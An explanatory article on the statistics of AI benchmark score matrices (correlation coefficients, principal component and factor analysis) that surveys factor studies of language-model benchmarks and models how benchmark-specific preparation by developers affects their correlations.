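# Do correlations among AI capability benchmarks weaken as developers optimize for them?

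## Score matrices, correlations and factors

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmarks for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding agents, cover school and university knowledge, competition mathematics, programming, instruction-following and many other areas. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, so people often replace many scores with a single index of capability and describe one model as simply stronger than another.

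A single index can summarize many benchmarks only while their scores are strongly correlated. If the correlations weaken, two models with the same index may differ considerably in chemistry or programming, and anyone who relies on the index to choose a model or judge its dangers will miss the difference. Kearns (2025) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the European Union's AI Act also uses benchmarks. The Act puts a general-purpose model in its "systemic risk" class if the model has high-impact capabilities, and it lists benchmarks among the means of establishing that.

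Developers know which benchmarks customers and regulators watch, and they train with those benchmarks in mind. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, describes this as a feedback loop that human intelligence testing lacks. Testing whether the loop weakens the correlations between benchmarks requires a few statistics, all calculated from a table of benchmark scores.

### The score matrix

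A score matrix has one row per model and one column per benchmark, and each cell holds a score. Real matrices are large and have many empty cells. Krakauer's covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of its cells are filled, largely because the newer benchmarks did not exist when the early models came out and few people run the old benchmarks on recent models. The invented matrix below is small enough to check by hand.

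| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 35 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 55 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| E | 90 | 70 | 80 |

The columns rise together, though not perfectly: model E leads in knowledge and coding, but model D beats it in mathematics.

### How far two benchmarks agree

Researchers measure the agreement between two columns with one of three correlation coefficients. Each ranges from −1 (perfect opposition) to 1 (perfect agreement).

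Pearson's r uses the scores themselves. To calculate it, we multiply each model's difference from the average on one benchmark by its difference from the average on the other, then average these products over all models. Dividing the result by both benchmarks' standard deviations gives r, which reaches 1 only when the models lie on a rising straight line. For knowledge and mathematics in the invented table, r is 0.93.

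Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores, so it equals 1 whenever one score always rises with the other, even if the relation is curved. Here ρ is 0.90.

Kendall's τ compares how two benchmarks order each pair of models. If C is the number of pairs they put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders, then τ = (C − D)/(C + D). Five models make ten pairs, and only the pair of models D and E changes places, so τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. With no ties, the share of misordered pairs is (1 − τ)/2, here 10%, as *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) explains.

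The choice of coefficient depends on the purpose. *MedGUIDE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical decisions, notes that Pearson suits a roughly linear relation between scores and is sensitive to outliers. Pearson is also the usual input to the methods described below. Spearman is safer when a test's scale is uneven, for instance when ten points near the top are much harder to gain than ten in the middle. Kendall suits a buyer who wants to know whether the model that scores higher on one test also scores higher on the other.

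The three are not interchangeable, so a 0.8 from one study may not be comparable with a 0.8 from another. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, examined more than 40 benchmarks and found that Pearson correlations were about 0.2 higher than Kendall correlations for the same pairs. They also found that correlations are unstable when calculated from only a few models. Kendall's τ between Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models they included. They recommend using at least ten, so the five-row table above serves only to illustrate the arithmetic.

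The choice of models can change the sign of a correlation. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) compared MATH, a set of competition problems, with MuSR, which tests reasoning over short stories. The correlation was about +0.5 across all 4,576 models on a public leaderboard, but −0.64 in a curated subset of 188. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to differences in model size. Because a correlation depends on the models as well as the benchmarks, a reported fall is hard to interpret without knowing whether the models also changed.

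### From many correlations to one dimension

Fourteen benchmarks have 91 pairwise correlations, too many to read one by one, so analysts summarize them with principal component analysis. They first rescale each benchmark's column of scores to mean 0 and variance 1 so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't dominate. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, given that the squared weights add up to 1. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all earlier components, until there are as many components as benchmarks.

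Each component's variance is an eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, written λ₁ for the first component, λ₂ for the next and so on. With K benchmarks the eigenvalues add up to K, since every rescaled column contributes a variance of 1. The first-component share is the part of this total that the first component captures:

first-component share = λ₁ / K

In the invented table, λ₁ is 2.84 out of 3, or about 95%, so one number per model accounts for nearly all the variation in the three columns.

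A simple case shows how the share follows from the correlations. Suppose that K benchmarks all correlate with one another at the same positive value r. By symmetry each gets the same weight in the first component. Every row of the correlation matrix then holds a single 1 (the benchmark with itself) and K − 1 copies of r, and the row's sum, 1 + (K − 1)r, is λ₁. The other eigenvalues all equal 1 − r. Hence:

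first-component share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Four benchmarks at r = 0.90 give 3.7/4, or 92.5%. At r = 0.73 they give 3.19/4, or about 80%. Real correlations are never all equal, but the formula holds up well: for two groups of models on four benchmarks, Krakauer reports mean correlations of 0.90 and 0.73 alongside shares of 92% and 80%. (When the correlations differ, putting their mean into the formula gives the lowest share possible.)

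Under this formula, uncorrelated benchmarks still produce a share of 1/K, which is 25% for four tests and 10% for ten, so shares from suites of different sizes are not directly comparable. The share also changes less than the correlations do. With four benchmarks, a drop of 0.10 in every correlation lowers the share by only 7.5 percentage points.

### Factor analysis and the general factor

Factor analysis starts from a different picture, in which each score has a common part and a part peculiar to the test. In Kearns's notation,

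x = Lf + e

where x is a model's list of benchmark scores, f its position on one or more underlying factors, L the table of loadings that says how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor, and e an error for each benchmark. Principal component analysis, read as a model of this kind, is the case with e set to zero. Kearns's objection to it is that quirks such as the wording of a prompt or a demand for a particular answer format then have nowhere to go except into the estimates of capability.

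If a single factor underlies a set of benchmarks that all correlate at r, it explains a fraction r of their variance. With four benchmarks correlated at 0.73, the factor explains 73% of the variance, while the first principal component explains 80% because it also captures some of the variance specific to each benchmark. Studies use both methods, and some of the differences between the percentages they report come only from the choice of method.

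The general factor is the single dimension along which models differ on all benchmarks at once. Analysts estimate it by either method. A model's residual on a benchmark is its actual score minus the score that the general factor predicts. Model D's first-component score predicts about 69 in mathematics, but the model scored 80, so its residual is +11. Training aimed at one test should show up first as a positive residual on that test, although a model that was unusually good at mathematics would also have a residual like Model D's.

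The idea comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that pupils' results in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and their ability to tell two tones apart, all correlated positively (between 0.40 and 0.83). He attributed this to "some common fundamental Function" or group of functions. Such a factor need not be a cause. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that a model in which separate abilities help one another grow, with no common source, can imply exactly the same covariances as a one-factor model.

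### How many dimensions are real?

Every score matrix has a first component, even one filled with random numbers. With few models, some columns will correlate by chance. According to *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026), the largest eigenvalue for K unrelated benchmarks and N models can reach about (1 + √(K/N))². For four benchmarks and 20 models, that ceiling is 2.09, so the first component could account for 52% of the variance even if the benchmarks shared no underlying ability. With 400 models, the ceiling drops to 1.21, or 30% of the variance.

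Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn devised in 1965, tests whether a component is larger than chance would typically produce. In the version that Krakauer uses, the analyst randomly shuffles each benchmark's scores among the models, so that any remaining correlation between benchmarks is due to chance. The analyst repeats the shuffle many times, computes the eigenvalues each time, and keeps only the components of the real data whose eigenvalues exceed those that shuffling typically produces. An older rule of thumb, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1 and tends to keep too many. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a parallel analysis of 156 models on 10 benchmarks that kept a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance.

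Passing the test makes a component unlikely to be a fluke of sampling. It does not settle how much room the remaining components take up, and for that several studies use the participation ratio, a measure borrowed from physics:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_K)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_K²)

The ratio ranges from 1, when one component holds all the variance, to K, when all K components share it equally. Values in between can be read as an effective number of dimensions, which need not be whole. For a correlation matrix, the numerator is K² and the ratio simplifies to K/(1 + (K − 1)q), where q is the average squared correlation between benchmarks. Four benchmarks that correlate at r = 0.90 therefore count as 1.17 dimensions, and four at r = 0.73 count as 1.54. Because the correlations are squared, a strong negative correlation lowers the ratio as much as an equally strong positive one,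 so a low ratio does not prove that the tests agree.

Sha and Zhao introduced the measure to AI benchmarks and found that the six scores of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, behaved like 1.7 dimensions. Across seven subsets of the models, the figure ranged from 1.49 to 2.20. It also depends on what the columns of the score matrix represent. For MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, it was 1.1 with the 14 subject areas as columns and 6.8 with the individual questions. Sha and Zhao treat the ratio as a quick screen for redundancy and an upper bound, and they warn against reading it as a count of separate abilities. That seems right, so the ratio is most useful for comparing results from the same benchmarks, at the same level of detail, on comparable sets of models.

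### Four ways to raise a score

"Optimizing for benchmarks" covers several practices, and a score matrix does not show which of them produced a given score.

Benchmarks exist to detect general improvement, in which a larger model, better data or a better training method raises performance on tasks the developer hadn't considered as well as on those it was tracking.

Training on the test task means using data that resembles a benchmark's task, but not the test questions. For example, before testing a model on a multiple-choice science benchmark, a developer might train it on thousands of newly written multiple-choice science questions. The model may learn some science, but it also learns the format, so it is not obvious from the score how much of the gain would carry over to open-ended questions.

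Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's actual questions or answers in the training data. It can happen unintentionally, since most benchmarks are public and developers gather much of their training text from the web. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers it could not have worked out, and Kearns calls the resulting scores unrealistic.

Both practices can amount to benchmark-specific preparation, meaning any training or tuning that raises a score on one benchmark or task type by more than it raises general ability. The difference between such preparation and general improvement is a matter of degree. Heavy practice on competition mathematics is preparation for MATH, but if it also makes a model better at physics and programming, some of it was general improvement.

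Selective testing or reporting does not change the model. A developer tries several versions or settings and publishes the best result, or leaves out the benchmarks on which the model did poorly. Kearns cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena. More subtly, if companies release only the models that did well in internal tests, the rows of any public score matrix are a filtered sample, and the correlations computed from them may be biased even when every score is accurate.

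## What factor studies of benchmark suites have found

Since 2023, researchers have applied factor analysis or principal component analysis to many tables of models' benchmark scores. In nearly all of them, most benchmarks correlate positively and one dimension accounts for much of the variation between models. Estimates of that share range from about half to more than 90%, and studies also differ in how many smaller dimensions they treat as meaningful. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models, tests and statistics, so a difference between an older estimate and a newer one does not necessarily reflect a trend.

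### The early studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public suite of standardized tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, selected three factors that together explained 82% of the variance. The paper names them after the tasks that depended on them most: comprehension (summarizing news articles, answering questions about a passage), reasoning (school mathematics, pattern puzzles) and language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text).

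These factors were correlated. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, which is consistent with a general factor underlying all three. Larger models scored higher on each factor. But even in this early sample, instruction tuning, a common stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, was associated with higher scores on reasoning (r = 0.44) and lower scores on language modelling (r = −0.50).

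The sample of 29 models was very small for factor analysis, and nine of them were versions of GPT-3 or its instruction-tuned successors. The fit was poor, with a comparative fit index of 0.70 when the usual minimum is 0.90. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced much the same grouping of tasks.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) covered far more models but a narrower set of tests. Ilić and Gignac downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They removed near-copies by clustering and then by comparing names and sizes, which left 591. All 12 tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for cognitive tests in people.

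Ilić and Gignac expected to find a general ability and four narrower ones, following a standard theory of human intelligence. That model produced negative variances, which are impossible, so they settled on a bifactor model, in which every test depends on a general factor and some tests also depend on a narrower factor unrelated to it. The general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in human studies. The only narrower factor combined knowledge with reading.

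Part of the gap between models and people comes from the tests. Some contained thousands of questions, which reduces random error and so raises correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. Nine of the 12 tests came from a single benchmark, MMLU, whose three composites of specialist knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or more. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this similarity may have inflated the general factor.

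### Larger matrices and finer structure

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used more varied tests and found eight factors, including general language understanding, long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues ran 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks, averaged the results over three wordings of each task, and applied principal axis factoring, a form of factor analysis. Tasks that look alike sometimes fell under different factors. For example, GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, fell under reasoning, while TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell under long-document comprehension.

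The count of eight factors depends heavily on the rule used to choose it. Maimon and colleagues used the lenient Kaiser criterion and required the factors to explain 85% of the variance. They don't present eight as the one correct count. Their stronger point is that models with similar overall ratings can differ greatly in their skills. For example, two models rated 1322 and 1316 on Chatbot Arena had quite different skill profiles.

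*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six rival factor structures on repeated samples of questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers six benchmarks. The data were more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions. The study used confirmatory factor analysis, which starts from a specified structure and checks how well it reproduces the observed correlations, whereas exploratory factor analysis infers from the data which tests belong together.

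| Structure | Misfit to correlations (RMSEA, lower is better) | Prediction of held-out answers (AUC, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| General factor acting through six benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General factor plus six unrelated benchmark factors (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
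| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The AUC is the probability that a fitted structure rates a correct answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. A structure with six unrelated factors predicts answers well but doesn't reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. The most flexible structure fits the correlations best but predicts new answers much worse, which is a sign of overfitting. Hardy and colleagues chose the plain bifactor model, which did well on both measures. But the flexible structures still fitted well after the team randomly shuffled questions between benchmarks, so benchmark names describe only part of what remains after removing the general factor.

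Hardy and colleagues also measured how consistently performance rises with model size. They calculated reliability as β²/(β² + v), where β is the average slope of performance against the logarithm of size and v is the variance of that slope across groups of models. Reliability was 0.53 for raw scores, meaning that the slope's standard deviation across groups was nearly as large as its average. It was 0.97 for the general factor. The two figures come from different models and are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the general factor rises with size much more consistently than raw scores do.

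Models using a chat template, which usually indicates instruction tuning, scored much higher on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following precise instructions (a coefficient of 1.82), but slightly lower on the general factor (−0.22). They also scored lower on the factor specific to MuSR, the story-reasoning test, although that estimate was less reliable. This is what one would expect if tuning for one type of task raised scores on the factor specific to that task without raising general ability.

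The group that contributed a model explained about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture (4%) or type of tuning (2%). That 9% includes the effects of training data, tuning recipes and how well a group documented its work, so it does not measure gaming. The contributor effect may still matter at the top of a ranking. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked models by the general factor, the order stayed broadly similar (ρ = 0.86), but only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

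### Is the general factor just model size?

Bigger models tend to be better at everything, so a score matrix that mixes small and large models will produce a strong first factor. Kearns argues that this factor is largely a stand-in for size. He used scores from the same leaderboard for 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the common variance, the part of the variance that the factors jointly explain.

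Kearns first used a simple method to remove the effect of model size. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve predicting the score from the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), subtracted the prediction, and correlated the remainders across tasks. The average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34. Size therefore accounts for a good part of the agreement between tasks, but among models of similar size, those that do better on one task still tend to do better on others.

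His "structured capabilities model" then builds size into the factor analysis:

B′ = L[w log n] + E

Here B′ is the table of scores after a logit transformation, which spreads out scores near the ends of the range. n is each model's parameter count, w measures how strongly each capability depends on size, and L and E are the loadings and errors, as before. In this model, two large factors replaced the dominant one. They account for 41% and 36% of the common variance, and a third factor accounts for 14%. Kearns concludes that the single general factor was an artifact of model size.

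His own comparison weakens that conclusion. When he applied the logit transformation without adding size, he got 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split. The change of scale, rather than the removal of size, seems to have split the dominant factor. The structured model predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than principal components, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.64). The simpler subtraction is better evidence, and it leaves a sizeable general factor.

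### The Epoch Capabilities Index and "Claudiness"

The studies above mostly used small open models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, covers the leading commercial models too, and summarizes each one with a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The difficulty is that old models have scores on old benchmarks, new models have scores on new ones, and the two sets overlap only in places. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to join them, using item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The core of the model is:

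expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, or how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. On a benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.1, a model with capability 150 should score 73%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 130 should score 27%.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the known scores. Any model scored on two benchmarks helps show which is harder, and chains of such overlaps allow comparisons between models that were never scored on the same benchmark. Stretching or shifting every C and D and adjusting the slopes to match would leave the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four benchmark scores to receive an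 index value. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now uses 41 benchmarks, and the current version adds Bayesian methods to express uncertainty.

Epoch AI's index formula assumes that each model has a single ability, so a high index value cannot show that only one ability exists. The evidence for that depends on how closely the formula's predictions match the real scores, and Epoch AI reports a close match. It also warns that developers can inflate a model's index by optimizing for certain benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

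Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the index, limited to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance. Its listed weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, to 0.19 for the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

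In the parallel analysis, a second component was borderline and the rest looked like noise. The second had positive weights on agent tasks, such as office work in a simulated company (0.42) and operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35), and negative weights on video questions (−0.35), a visual physics test (−0.28) and the hardest mathematics (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" and linked it to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding.

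The component is weak evidence by itself, because it was barely larger than random data would produce. But noise would be unlikely to sort models so neatly by developer, which suggests that a company's priorities can visibly affect benchmark scores even while general capability dominates them. That dominance is harder to interpret because, as Epoch AI notes, one deep ability and a policy of improving everything at once would produce similar scores.

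In a separate analysis, Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The small gap supports a general dimension, although a correlation from five models can be very unstable.

A single index also fits poorly when human test-takers are included. Most people find the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI easy and score near chance on GPQA, while many models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI, and no single ranking can produce both results. A September 2026 extension of the index therefore gave each test-taker four skills: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy" question answering. It predicted held-out scores much better than the one-skill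 version. However, only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had scores, and repeated runs settled on different skills until the analysts added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The legacy skill is especially doubtful because nobody had run its main benchmarks on models newer than mid-2024. The better predictions show that a single number misses some differences in ability, but the labels for the four skills are much less certain.

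### One dominant factor, with some information left over

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found a similar result in a more complete matrix of recent models. It used a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot, for which a single operator had tested every model in the same way. Each row was a model at a particular reasoning or effort setting, and 96 rows had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first principal component explained 79% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept only one factor.

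Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and customer service at a bank. Zhu fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis. Under the planned rule, these four benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Three factors estimated from the other 11 benchmarks predicted a model's score on a work benchmark slightly better than a plain average did, explaining 81% of the variation compared with 77%. The factors had this advantage with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but the average did better with methods that use decision trees.

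These results are compatible because a second dimension can be too weak to pass a significance test with 96 rows and still carry a little useful information. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) also found that two dimensions, rather than one, gave the best predictions of missing scores in a large public matrix. In the largest blocks of that matrix with no missing scores, two factors explained more than 90% of the variance.

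### Why the shares differ

Some of the percentages in these studies are shares of total variance, and others are shares of common variance, which are usually higher.

| Study | Models or settings | Tests | Largest dimension | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% | total variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% | common variance |
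| Epoch AI | models with 8 or more scores | created since 2023 | about 50% | total variance, gaps filled in |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | total variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | total variance |

The 33% is low partly because Burnell and colleagues divided the variance among three correlated factors instead of first extracting a general factor.

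Models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test, so a benchmark that covers a wide span of release dates tends to correlate more strongly with others. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete and covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other tests.

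Correlations among tests can fall sharply when the models being compared are closer in general ability, an effect called range restriction. Suppose each score is the sum of general ability, with variance V, and something specific to the test, with variance S. The correlation between any two tests is then V/(V + S). If V is 4 and S is 1, the correlation is 0.80, and the first component of ten tests accounts for 82% of the variance. If the models' general abilities are only half as spread out, V drops to 1, the correlation drops to 0.50 and the first component's share drops to 55%, although nothing about the tests or the models' training has changed.

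Zhu estimated the effect of release dates by subtracting each benchmark's trend over time and repeating the factor analysis. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the uncertainty interval for the drop included zero. The subtraction also removes real progress, so the lower figure describes how models differ beyond what their release dates predict and isn't a corrected estimate of the general factor.

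**Small and frontier models.** Model size affects correlations in much the same way as release date. The Open LLM Leaderboard includes models from under 1 billion to more than 140 billion parameters, and Kearns's subtraction shows how much of the agreement between tasks depends on that range. Ilić and Gignac found that general ability rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that, so a study limited to the largest models would miss the steep rise. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their frontier models, so researchers studying them have to rely on release dates instead.

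Many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues warn that treating them as independent makes results look more precise than they are and biases them towards the most popular model families. It can also raise or lower the share of variance that the general factor explains. Many copies of one weak model and one strong model would inflate that share, while many variants of a single model would reduce it by giving more weight to the small differences that tuning makes.

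The evidence is mixed on whether near-copies of models affect the results. Ilić and Gignac got similar results as they applied stricter rules for excluding near-copies, which reduced their sample from 2,415 models to 1,599 and then 591. When Zhu kept one row per base model, the first factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, although the number of complete rows only fell from 96 to 89. Because this share can change by about 16 points after a modest change in the sample, it is too sensitive to detect a small trend reliably.

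**Missing scores.** Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. This can raise correlations, because an estimated score tends to follow the pattern of the others and miss a model's particular strengths. It can also add noise if two models look similar only because they share few tests. Epoch AI's share is the lowest of the principal component results in the table, so filling gaps does not guarantee a high share. Using only complete rows avoids estimating scores but favours models and benchmarks popular enough to have been run together. Of the 421 rows that met Zhu's basic coverage rule, 96 were complete.

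The choice of benchmarks affects the size of the first component, which is larger when the tests are similar. Even within BIG-Bench Hard, Kearns found a correlation of 0.93 between two tasks about looking up items in a list, but only 0.11 between a sports task and a logic puzzle about liars. The number of tests also matters. With only five tests and 19 models, as in Krakauer's analysis, the first component of unrelated tests can explain up to about 46% of the variance by chance, so 90% is less far above chance than it looks.

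*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests with 23 tasks and ten models, reports an even higher figure, 95%, but it may not be comparable to the others. The audit describes a 23-by-10 matrix with standardized columns. If the columns are the ten models, the component measures how far the models agree on which tasks are hard, not whether a model that does well on one task does well on the rest.

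### Fixing the dimensions in advance

The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers with their own evaluation system, thinks these problems are built into factor analysis. Factors describe how the members of a group differ, so an ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, cannot appear as a factor. In psychology this does limited harm because human abilities change slowly and researchers spent decades assembling varied tests. AI models change every few months, and their benchmarks cover a narrower range. The team cites the conflicting counts of one, two and three factors as a sign of the problem, and argues that so few abilities are hard to reconcile with the uneven performance of real models. It makes the same criticism of Epoch AI's index, whose scale depends on which models and benchmarks it includes.

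Their alternative is to choose the dimensions first. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), later published in *Nature*, the group defined 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, including attention, several sorts of reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. Each question is rated on each demand using a written rubric. Ratings start at 0, and 5+ covers anything beyond the rubric's highest example. The resulting collection has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). Plotting a model's success rate against the level of each demand gives a profile of its abilities. The ratings describe the questions, so they do not change when new models are released.

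The profiles predict individual answers fairly well. For 15 models, the AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and from 0.73 to 0.85 on tasks the predictor had not seen. The ratings also showed that nine of the 14 benchmarks checked measured none of the demands their designers claimed.

The objection about samples is correct, as the algebra above illustrates. It matters less for whether correlations have changed, because that question is about how particular groups of models differ, but the groups must be comparable. The factor counts conflict partly because the models and tests change, but they also depend on the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. Under a stricter rule, Maimon and colleagues would probably have kept fewer than eight.

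Models can also perform unevenly across benchmarks even when the general factor is strong. If the factor explains 75% of the variance on a benchmark, the residuals have half the standard deviation of the scores, since √0.25 = 0.5. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 16 points, roughly a third of models would land more than 8 points above or below the general factor's prediction, which is a large difference for someone choosing a model for one job.

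Fixed scales also depend on choices. Experts chose the 18 dimensions, the questions came from existing benchmarks, and the 15 models came from only three families. The team says the original version, from March 2025, needs updating for newer models and agents. If models that are strong on one of the 18 abilities tend to be strong on the others, a factor analysis of the profiles could again find a general factor. A rubric can fix how demanding a question is, but it doesn't show whether a model worked out the answer or had seen it in training. A model that had memorized the hard questions would therefore get a profile that overstates its abilities.

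## How training for a benchmark changes its correlation with others

Factor studies measure how strongly benchmarks correlate but don't explain why. Writing each score as a sum of parts and working out what each part contributes can show how preparation changes a correlation. The effect depends less on how much developers prepare than on how unevenly they do it.

### A score in three parts

Let model i's score on benchmark j be

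xᵢⱼ = gᵢ + pᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where g is general ability, p is the boost from benchmark-specific preparation and e is noise, such as luck in which questions the benchmark happens to contain. The noise is unrelated to everything else. Real benchmarks depend on general ability to different degrees, and also on narrower skills, but this simple version is enough to compare causes.

Let G, P and E be the variances of ability, preparation and noise across models. Let c be the covariance between preparation for one benchmark and preparation for another, and k the covariance between ability and preparation. The covariance of two benchmarks is then G + 2k + c, with k counted once for each benchmark's preparation. Each benchmark has variance G + P + E + 2k. Dividing one by the other gives the correlation:

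r = (G + 2k + c) / (G + P + E + 2k)

All cases below have E = 0.2. The last column shows the first-component share, calculated with the earlier formula, for four benchmarks whose pairwise correlations all equal r.

| Case | G | P | c | k | r | First-component share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 87.5% |
| Equal preparation for all models | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 87.5% |
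| Independent preparation | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 69.1% |
| Broad preparation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.82 | 86.8% |
| Fixed budget | 1 | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.50 | 62.5% |
| Stronger developers prepare more | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 77.2% |
| Similar models, no preparation | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 66.7% |

### Uneven, broad and equal preparation

Most people who expect correlations to weaken are thinking of independent preparation. One developer concentrates on mathematics, another on coding, and neither choice predicts the developer's other choices. This preparation adds variation to each benchmark's scores that the other benchmark doesn't share, so r falls from 0.83 to 0.59. If developers prepare for only one of the two benchmarks, r falls less, to 1/√(1.2 × 1.7), or 0.70.

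If developers who prepare heavily for one benchmark instead tend to prepare heavily for all of them, the same amount of preparation as before gives an r of 0.82, compared with 0.83 without any. When preparation is unrelated to ability, it raises r if the correlation in preparation across benchmarks is higher than the correlation between scores would be without preparation. In the table, the correlation in preparation is 0.4/0.5 = 0.80, so r falls slightly. If c were 0.45, that correlation would be 0.90 and r would rise to 0.85.

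A fixed budget has the opposite effect, because effort spent on one benchmark can't be spent on another. If every developer divides the same total among K benchmarks, c equals −P/(K − 1), which is −0.17 for four benchmarks. The −0.15 in the table corresponds to a slightly looser constraint. With ten benchmarks, c would be only −0.06 and r would be 0.56, so a fixed budget matters most when it is divided among few benchmarks.

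Training on one subject can also undo what a model learned from another. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. After science training it scored 38.3% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but further training on mathematics cut the score to 25.4%. When mathematics came first and science second, it scored 40.8%. Training on a mix of mathematics, science and logic problems gave 40.0% on GPQA and 95.4% on a logic test, on which training on logic alone gave 88.1%. The trade-off in this experiment therefore came from the order of training rather than from a lack of capacity in the model.

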